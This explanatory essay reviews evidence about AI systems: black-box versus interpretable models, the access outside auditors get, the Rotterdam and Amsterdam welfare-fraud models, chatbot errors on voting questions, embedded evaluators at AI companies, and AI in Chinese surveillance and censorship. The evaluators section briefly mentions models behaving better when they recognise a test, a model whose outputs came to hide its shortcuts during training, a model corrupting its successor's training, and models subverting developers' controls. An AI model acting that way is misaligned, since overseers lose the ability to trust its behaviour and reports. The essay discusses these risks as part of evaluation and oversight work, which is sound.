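The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that good evidence of results can be enough to justify using a system without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Medical theories have also been wrong often enough that a convincing explanation can lead doctors to trust a useless treatment. London would rather regulators check how accurate and reliable an AI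 system is at a particular task, and limit its use to that task.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues mainly against building a complex model first and explaining it afterwards with a simpler one. A simple model that agrees with the complex one in 90% of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and if it agreed in every case, nobody would need the complex model. Rudin wants people to use models they can understand from the start, and argues that these are often just as accurate when the data consists of meaningful categories such as age and criminal record. Three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret program that some American courts use.

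*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known medical case that supports Rudin. Researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a readable one contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them intensive care. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was saving them. A doctor reading the rule could see at once that it was dangerous, even though it would have tested as accurate on past records.

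London could reply that this shows the need for better trials. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have exposed the problem without anyone reading a rule. But it would also have put patients with asthma at risk, so it is better to read the model first if it is readable. A trial is still needed after that, because a rule that looks sensible may do harm.

### When contexts change

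London's approach works best when the system, like a medicine, stays the same. It suits a program for reading mammograms if the hospital keeps one version, uses it for one purpose and continues to check the results. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because a trial of last year's version on last year's questions may be a poor guide to how the current version answers current questions.

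Rudin's approach works better for changes that someone notices. If a hospital stops giving pneumonia patients with asthma extra care, anyone who knows about the new policy and can read the model will see that the asthma rule no longer holds, and can correct it before more patients die. But readable rules don't help with changes that nobody notices. If the police quietly stop making arrests for minor drug offences, three rules for predicting rearrest will look as reasonable as before, but their predictions will become too high, and only new records of outcomes would reveal the error.

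Rudin's alternative is also unavailable for chatbots. A court has little excuse for using a secret program if three rules are just as accurate, but nobody knows how to build a chatbot whose workings a person can read like a short list of rules. Most of the evidence about a chatbot therefore has to come from outcomes, which need to be checked again whenever the product or its use changes. Written reasoning and internal activity can show where to look first, but an explanation that is right in one context may not hold in another. Lindsey's update says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

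## Audits and investigations by outsiders

Transparency scores measure what companies publish. An outside auditor can sometimes see much more, and can compare what a developer says about a system with what the system does. How much the auditor can establish depends largely on what the developer lets them examine.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels:

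| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Look for failures by trying inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | The weights, internal activity and freedom to train the model further | Mount stronger attacks, study what the model represents, and look for hidden abilities |
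| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, the company's own test results, and help from its staff | Trace problems to their causes and choose better tests |

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal. Answers that shift to suit the user confirm the problem, but unchanged answers don't rule it out for questions the auditor didn't ask. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. Casper and colleagues give this example, but such a reassuring result is probably rare, since capable models pick up a lot about their users. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether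 the model uses that information.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that. An auditor who can retrain a copy of a model can therefore test what it would be able to do if somebody stole the weights, and estimate the risk. Documents can also suggest which biases an auditor should look for, for example if they show that the people who rated the model's answers all came from one country.

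Companies have argued for less access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more moderate case for black-box access, as the minimum any audit needs. Tests with this access show how the system behaves, while a document may describe only what the developer meant to build.

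Leaks are a reasonable worry, but Casper and colleagues think companies can reduce the risk from auditors to about the risk their own employees pose. A company can run the auditor's tests on its own servers without releasing the weights, or invite auditors to work in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors. The law can also require auditors to keep company secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, as it does in finance.

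### Rotterdam's fraud-scoring model

Journalists obtained nearly all of these kinds of access to a system that the city of Rotterdam had used. From 2017 to 2021, a model built with the consultancy Accenture scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. Each year, officials investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some investigators visited homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors in their paperwork.

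Lighthouse Reports (2023), a newsroom that investigated the system with WIRED magazine, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts summarising it. The code behind the charts turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are much less forthcoming.

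The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person. It drew on 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports ran two kinds of test on it:

- **Who scores high.** The reporters ran the real training data through the model and compared how often different groups landed in the top 10% of scores.
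- **What raises a score.** They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any difference in a person's two scores came from the gender input.

The second test matters because the women in the data might, for example, have scored higher only due to being younger. The reporters found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people with roommates, and people with money or drug problems. Weak Dutch language skills also raised scores. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. WIRED's story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

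The reporters couldn't tell whether Rotterdam's model was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city didn't give them the results of investigations for each group. The groups with high scores may have broken the rules more often. The training data can't be used to check this, because it covers only people the city had already chosen to investigate, and its "fraud" label includes honest mistakes.

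The evidence on accuracy is harder to dismiss. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at detecting fraud. If checking 100 people at random turned up 20 violations, checking 100 people chosen by the model would turn up 30, and the other 70 would be investigated for nothing. One expert who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the model was a weak basis for searching people's homes.

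Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. By then, government-backed auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias the results, according to another WIRED story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city says its own assessments also found bias that it couldn't remove. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script.

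### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for similar material in January 2023, the city complied immediately. Amsterdam was developing a model to pick out welfare applications to investigate. It wanted the model to be fairer than its caseworkers, and it wanted to investigate fewer people while finding problems among a larger share of those it investigated. The model was the readable kind that Rudin recommends, so people could see how each input affected the score. It used 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnicity.

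Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and received totals for each group. The results included investigators' verdicts, so the reporters could calculate the error rates they had lacked in Rotterdam. They had to trust the city's numbers, though, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The figures largely matched internal reports, and the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

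The first version of the model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship by the first three measures, but against Dutch citizens by the last, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong. Amsterdam chose the second measure, reasoning that the burden of needless investigations should fall equally on every group. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost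 twice as likely as those with a Western one.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the model's association between non-Western applicants and problems, and the share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal in the two groups.

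Closing one gap tends to open others. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the first model correctly flagged about 354 and wrongly flagged 177. If the city had cut the wrong flags to 137, the same as for Dutch applicants, and kept the correct ones, 28% of flagged non-Dutch applicants would have been innocent, compared with 40% of flagged Dutch applicants. The gap in the share of flagged applicants who were innocent would have nearly doubled. When a larger share of one group's applications deserves investigation, any model that wrongly flags some people will be unequal on at least one of these measures. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew after the reweighting, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

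### Why the fairness did not last

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model to screen all new welfare applications. The bias came back, mostly in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem was hardly higher than under the caseworkers. The city shelved the project that November.

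The training data largely explains the extra investigations. The city built it from past investigations, so more than half of the applications in it deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city investigated anyone who scored above 0.56. If the scores were accurate on the training data, an applicant there who scored just above 0.56 had roughly a 56% chance of needing investigation. If only 7% of real applications need it, and they otherwise resemble the ones in training, the same score means a chance of about 9%. Raising the threshold would have prevented many of the extra investigations.

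The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't settle on a cause. The reweighting may have suited the mix of applicants in the old data but been too strong for the people who applied in the summer of 2023. The labels may have contributed, since the city admitted that deciding what deserved investigation was partly subjective. Some of the change may be chance, because three months of applications yield a limited number of errors for each group.

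The pilot had no control group, because the model replaced all of the caseworkers' screening. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods on the same kind of applicants over the same months. Amsterdam still handled its model much better than Rotterdam did. It tested the first model on recent applications without affecting the applicants, measured what happened in the pilot, and stopped after three months, while Rotterdam took four years to stop.

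People who agree on these facts still disagree about what to conclude. According to an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning, who championed the project, saw the model as progress towards a fairer welfare system. De Zwart, a critic, thought it threatened recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot is strong evidence against this particular model but weaker evidence that no such model could work, and it doesn't settle whether a city should score its poorest residents at all.

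Both investigations relied on public records laws, which don't apply to private companies and are of little help to reporters studying policing in China.

### Seven chatbots and the voting questions

People outside a company can test its chatbot without permission, but they may not know exactly what they are testing. Before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot got the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, so readers can learn little about any one product from the overall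 rate.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Companies use this interface to build their own products on Claude, and it can lack instructions and tools that Anthropic adds to its own website. Without web search, for instance, a model may give a registration deadline from an earlier election.

The objection about interfaces could matter a great deal. Suppose half of Claude's answers had come from the developer interface, with 50% wrong, and half from the website, with 16% wrong. The average would be 33%, about what the test found, but a voter using the website would get wrong answers only about half as often. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the choice of interface doesn't explain Claude's error rate. Publishing a separate error rate for each interface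 would let readers check this.

Both interfaces are worth testing, because voters use the website and a newspaper building its own election guide on Claude would use the developer interface. Auditors just have to state which system they tested, including the model version, the date, the instructions, and whether web search was on. OpenAI similarly asks outside evaluators to report the tools, the budget and the safeguard settings they used. Dates matter because companies respond to bad results. Microsoft says it has improved Copilot's election answers, so October's figure may already be out of date.

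*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI companies' safety reports often leave out how outside evaluators carried out their tests. It adds that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks.

### Testing the finished model

For the most advanced models, people now disagree about when outsiders should get access, as well as how much. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 sharpened the dispute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why such tests are not enough:

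- Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and some of the worst risks may arise then. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use.
- A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

Training can also hide a problem, as in Google's run with the accidental penalty. Someone who could compare copies of that model saved at different stages might have noticed that its outputs mentioned fewer of its shortcuts as training went on.

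Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo would benefit, since it is one of the few organisations that would do the work, but its argument is sound for risks that arise inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluation is common in fields such as nuclear power, while most outside evaluators of AI have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

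In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. More than 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such evaluations credible.

### What evaluators can see and publish

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December. Several fall short of what the letter asked for:

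| The open letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| The same access as highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Publication, with temporary redactions for reasons such as security and privacy | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
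| Direct communication with the company's board | The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. The safety committee will see those results, but the public won't. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

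Apollo has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

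NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees can point out what evaluators have missed, but if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about the company may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

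More access wouldn't guarantee useful results, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. An evaluator could spend four months inside a company and leave with only a general impression. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove this claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is true.

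Even a perfect version of this programme would leave most everyday harms unexamined. The first assessments concentrate on how models behave in training and inside the company. They won't show how often ChatGPT gives voters the wrong deadline or patients bad advice, because that requires evidence about what happens to people outside the company.

### Doubts about independence

The company being evaluated usually controls much of the evaluation. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the leading companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, says many people question the independence of the AI evaluation field and the state of its science. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad,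 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Rules about money and jobs can only partly protect evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, which Transluce will use to document its conditions. Bak-Coleman finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting work and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter rules could close those gaps, but it is harder to remove the incentive to protect future access, since an evaluator who publishes a damning report may not be invited back. Transluce, for instance, hopes to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in 2027.

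An incentive to be lenient doesn't prove that any outside evaluator has been lenient. NPR notes that these evaluators have raised public awareness of risks, and that a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for regulation. The concern is stronger when the evaluator's work mainly serves the company. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

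### Whether companies act on the findings

A rigorous, independent evaluation can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies and governments had responded to outside findings. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on access. The study covered 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

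For 154 (86%) of those 179 findings, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce a fix without crediting the people who found the problem. If companies had dealt with half of the 154 in these ways, 43% of findings would remain unaddressed. Outsiders can't tell how many they dealt with, and customers can't check whether an unannounced fix worked. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs,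 modelled on those in fields such as medicine and transport.

The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations make sense only if regulations require outside audits and require action when the results are worrying. It also argues that work on evaluations draws effort away from passing such regulations. The Belfer Center's figures fit the claim that voluntary evaluation has weak effects, but they don't show that people who work on evaluations would otherwise have won stricter laws. Published findings can also help make the case for such laws.

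Part of the post's proposal is now law in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes early work on giving auditors secure access as this becomes a legal obligation. A compliance audit is narrower than a duty to fix whatever an evaluator finds, so a company could pass one without correcting an AI system that gives the wrong voting deadline.

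## Evidence on AI in authoritarian states

Rotterdam gave journalists its fraud-scoring model after nearly two years of requests under freedom-of-information law. People flagged by the police in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, have no such law to rely on and nowhere safe to complain. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* explained in 2019 that China has no independent courts or free press, and that the ministry that runs the police doesn't have to tell the public or other agencies about its surveillance.

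Victims also take a risk by talking. Human Rights Watch changed the names of the former Xinjiang residents it quoted, and withheld their ethnicity, where they came from and where it had met them. When almost nobody dares to report abuse, counting reports is a very poor way to estimate how much abuse occurs.

Police forces and technology companies publish a lot about their systems, but often to advertise them. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) warn in *The party's AI*, a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that Chinese officials and vendors have a motive to exaggerate, because they want to look advanced and aligned with national policy. A Chinese police force that says it watches everyone may therefore be exaggerating to promote itself, whereas a force in a democracy that admitted this would probably be telling the truth, since the admission would hurt it.

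### Existence, accuracy and control

A surveillance system may not work, but even an inaccurate one can control people. If residents believe that cameras will recognise anyone who joins a protest, they may stay at home even if the software usually fails. Uncertainty about the rules can have the same effect. One man told Human Rights Watch that police had stopped his car and plugged his phone into a device. He said people were scared because they didn't know which apps or websites counted as unlawful.

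An inaccurate system can also do more harm than an accurate one. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Suppose that one in 10,000 of them, or 1,300 people, were planning violence, and that a program flagged 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,170 people who were planning violence and about 650,000 who were not. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would prevent about 520,000 innocent people from being flagged.

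Accuracy also depends on what the police are looking for. A program might correctly detect that someone uses WhatsApp but be useless for predicting violence. If the police detain people for using WhatsApp, a better detector will lead them to detain more innocent people.

### The Xinjiang police app

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of a police app from Xinjiang in early 2018. Officials used it to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central system that gathers data on residents from cameras, checkpoints, home visits and other sources. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, examined the app's code and rebuilt many of its screens. A person who already knew the app recognised the screenshots.

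The app prompted officials to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. It listed 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and 36 types of people for special attention. The central system also directed officials to investigate people who had used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone else, or stayed abroad "for too long".

Much of the system seemed to work by simple rules, although Chinese authorities had advertised something more sophisticated. One rule required officials to investigate the driver of a car if the driver was not its registered owner. The rules created a lot of work, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up.

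The code of the Xinjiang police app that Human Rights Watch examined is excellent evidence that the system existed and of what it looked for, because the developers weren't writing for the public. It is much weaker evidence of how the central system chose people to flag. Human Rights Watch had no password and didn't connect to the servers, so it couldn't see those decisions or check how often they were wrong. Code in an app also doesn't prove that anyone used it. The app contained facial-recognition code from the Chinese company Face++ for logging in, but Human Rights Watch found that it didn't work. The copy of the app dates from November 2017, so it can't show what the police in Xinjiang use now.

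### Leaks, tenders and banned accounts

Leaked documents can connect a system to what happened to people. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, leaked Chinese government documents that included a bulletin about the same platform. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent more than 15,000 people to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps. The bulletin is strong evidence that officials acted on the flags, but it doesn't show whether the people were dangerous or whether that week was typical.

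AI companies sometimes discover from their own records that states are using their systems. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The users claimed the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. OpenAI could see what the users had asked for, but its only evidence of what the tool did was their own claims. Such reports also miss anyone who uses a Chinese model or avoids detection.

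Ryan and colleagues relied heavily on public tenders, police announcements and state media. In 2023, for instance, a town in Shanghai sought software to spot illegally parked cars, monitor crowds and send alarms to the district's "City Brain", which combines data from many sensors. A tender is good evidence of what the buyer wanted, since the supplier has to meet its terms, but it doesn't show whether the software worked after delivery.

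Success stories are even harder to use as evidence. In 2020 a newspaper run by China's police ministry reported that a system in Hangzhou had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. The story may well be true, but the newspaper had little reason to report on people the system had misidentified. Without the number of mistaken alerts, nobody can tell whether the arrest was typical.

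Ryan and colleagues also describe a system in Shanghai that compiles evidence for prosecutors and can recommend sentences, and a prison in Guangzhou where software flags inmates who supposedly look angry at roll call. Defence lawyers can't see or challenge the Shanghai model. The ASPI team did not scrutinise such claims in detail and accepts that some may be marketing or propaganda, but argues that even exaggerated claims show what the authorities hope to build. That seems right, as long as the claims aren't taken as evidence that the systems work.

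Job advertisements may be more reliable, since employers have little reason to recruit people they don't need. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for online censors in China. AI now does much of the work of finding and deleting posts, but companies still hire people for the cultural and political judgement that the software lacks.

Other organisations try to measure repression as a whole. Freedom House, an American research organisation, rates internet freedom using experts' answers to a fixed set of questions. In 2025 it ranked China and Myanmar last. Its ratings combine website blocking, arrests, surveillance and much else, so they can't show how much of the repression is due to AI.

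### Protests and police purchases

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on whether AI helps governments control people. It compares records of unrest and government contracts across Chinese prefectures, the level of government just below the province. The unrest data cover 9,267 protests, demands and threats that software found in news reports from 2014 to 2020. The contract data cover nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

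When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases of facial recognition by its police rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were mostly responding to it.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases then reduced unrest. Prefectures with the most unrest buy the most facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which the police can't control. Conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people protest, especially when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. They used a statistical procedure to find the conditions that best predicted unrest, then tested whether those conditions had less effect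 in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

After adjusting for differences in local income, population and government revenue, one standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about 28%. The paper's standard error implies an interval of roughly 2% to 54%, if we treat the effect of the weather itself as exact. Facial recognition therefore probably reduced unrest, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

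The main weakness is that the weather is random but the purchases are not. A police force that buys facial recognition may also recruit informers or visit more homes, and these measures could be what keeps people off the streets. Beraja and colleagues ran several checks:

- AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest.
- Past unrest didn't change the effect of the weather, so the result doesn't seem to come from a general crackdown after earlier protests.
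- Allowing for police hiring barely changed the estimate.

These checks make the result more believable, but they can't rule out the effect of another measure that the police introduced at the same time and no dataset includes. The comparison with other public bodies is also less decisive than it looks, because their AI reduced the effect of the weather by about 5%, and the interval for that estimate overlaps the one for police AI.

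Another concern is that the researchers counted unrest from news reports. If a prefecture that bought facial recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if people protested just as often. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, though it would be good to repeat the result with a count of protests that doesn't depend on the news.

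The study doesn't establish whether facial recognition worked by identifying protesters or by frightening people. Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce unrest, even though people can see cameras but not the software behind them. This counts against the simplest version of the fear explanation, but residents may have learned about the software in other ways.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data end before police forces began using large language models, so their result may not apply to these models.

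### Cheaper repression or misinformed rulers

Researchers disagree about whether AI strengthens autocrats overall. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, argues that it does, partly because software costs much less than traditional surveillance. AI also helps dictators deal with their dependence on police and officials who may not be loyal. The Xinjiang app fits this argument, since it scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and recorded their location when they submitted reports. In the Chinese prefectures, police departments that had bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers a year later.

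Surveillance in Xinjiang required a lot of labour, though. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and Human Rights Watch doubted that they could sustain this for long. Language models might now do some of that work, which would make Feldstein's argument stronger than it was in 2019.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue the opposite, that AI can make an autocrat's decisions worse. A democratic government that misjudges its citizens may learn of its mistake from a newspaper or an election. An autocrat has fewer ways to find out, and an AI system trained on what frightened people say may confirm what the ruler already believes. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, defends this view against the historian Yuval Harari, who argued that AI would favour dictatorships.

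The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument with Chinese censorship data. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression. A likely reason, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), is that people who fear punishment keep quiet or use puns and coded language, so the software has fewer clear examples of dissent to learn from.

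Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people oppose a policy, but 270 of them are afraid to post about it. If everyone else posts an honest opinion, only 30 of the 730 posts will be critical, or about 4%. Collecting posts from ten million people in the same situation would only give a more precise estimate of the same 4%. This is why Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more data, more computing power and better algorithms won't solve the problem.

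Data from abroad might partly make up for the lack of open criticism in authoritarian states. Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* points out that text from democracies can help to train AI for repression. For example, a Chinese speaker in Toronto can criticise the Chinese government openly, and censorship software can learn from the post. This would probably help the software to recognise familiar criticisms, but would help less with new puns used inside China.

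Both sides may be right about different tasks, because a government could become very good at finding people but remain poor at understanding what they think. Fear changes what people write but not the photographs on their identity cards. Ryan and colleagues report that during the 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, police traced and visited even some protesters who had covered their faces.

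The fall in protests is consistent with both positions too. Some scholars believe that news of local protests helps China's central government discover when local officials are governing badly. If facial recognition prevents those protests, it gives the government more control but also deprives it of this information.

Two studies would help to settle the disagreement. In the first, researchers could compare a government's AI-based estimates of public opinion with anonymous surveys, in places with different levels of repression. If Farrell and colleagues are right, the errors should be larger where repression is worse. In the second, researchers could follow the Chinese prefectures for another ten years. If AI mainly strengthens rulers, unrest should stay low with fewer police. If AI mainly misinforms them, protests might become rarer but larger, and surprise the government more often. Researchers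 could attempt the second study with public records, but the first would probably require leaked government estimates.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Anyone can ask a Chinese chatbot questions, so censorship in these models is much easier to study than the use of AI in policing. The censorship rules are also public. A Chinese national standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of a set they should answer. A test set based on the rules labels "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" a violation of socialist values.

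Ryan and colleagues tested whether models also censor pictures. They showed four Chinese and two American models images of 12 sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, along with less sensitive images for comparison. They asked for descriptions in English and in both the simplified and traditional forms of written Chinese, and ran every test three times. How often Alibaba's model Qwen answered depended heavily on who was hosting it:

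| Host and language | Share of sensitive images that Qwen described |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's international service | Less than 30% |
| American host, English | 98% |
| American host, simplified Chinese | 80% |
| American host, traditional Chinese | 65% |

The gap between the hosts suggests that much of the censorship came from filters Alibaba placed around the model. The refusals that remained on the American host probably came from the model's training. A company that downloads Qwen can therefore avoid the filters but still get some of the censorship.

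Alibaba's service also refused to describe about 15% of a set of images that mostly showed protests with no connection to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. The American host described all of them. The filter seems to have treated protest itself as sensitive.

Models can also censor their descriptions of images. Ryan and colleagues showed Baidu's Ernie a photograph of a protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Its answer in English mentioned the government's persecution of the group, while its answer in simplified Chinese warned the user against cults.

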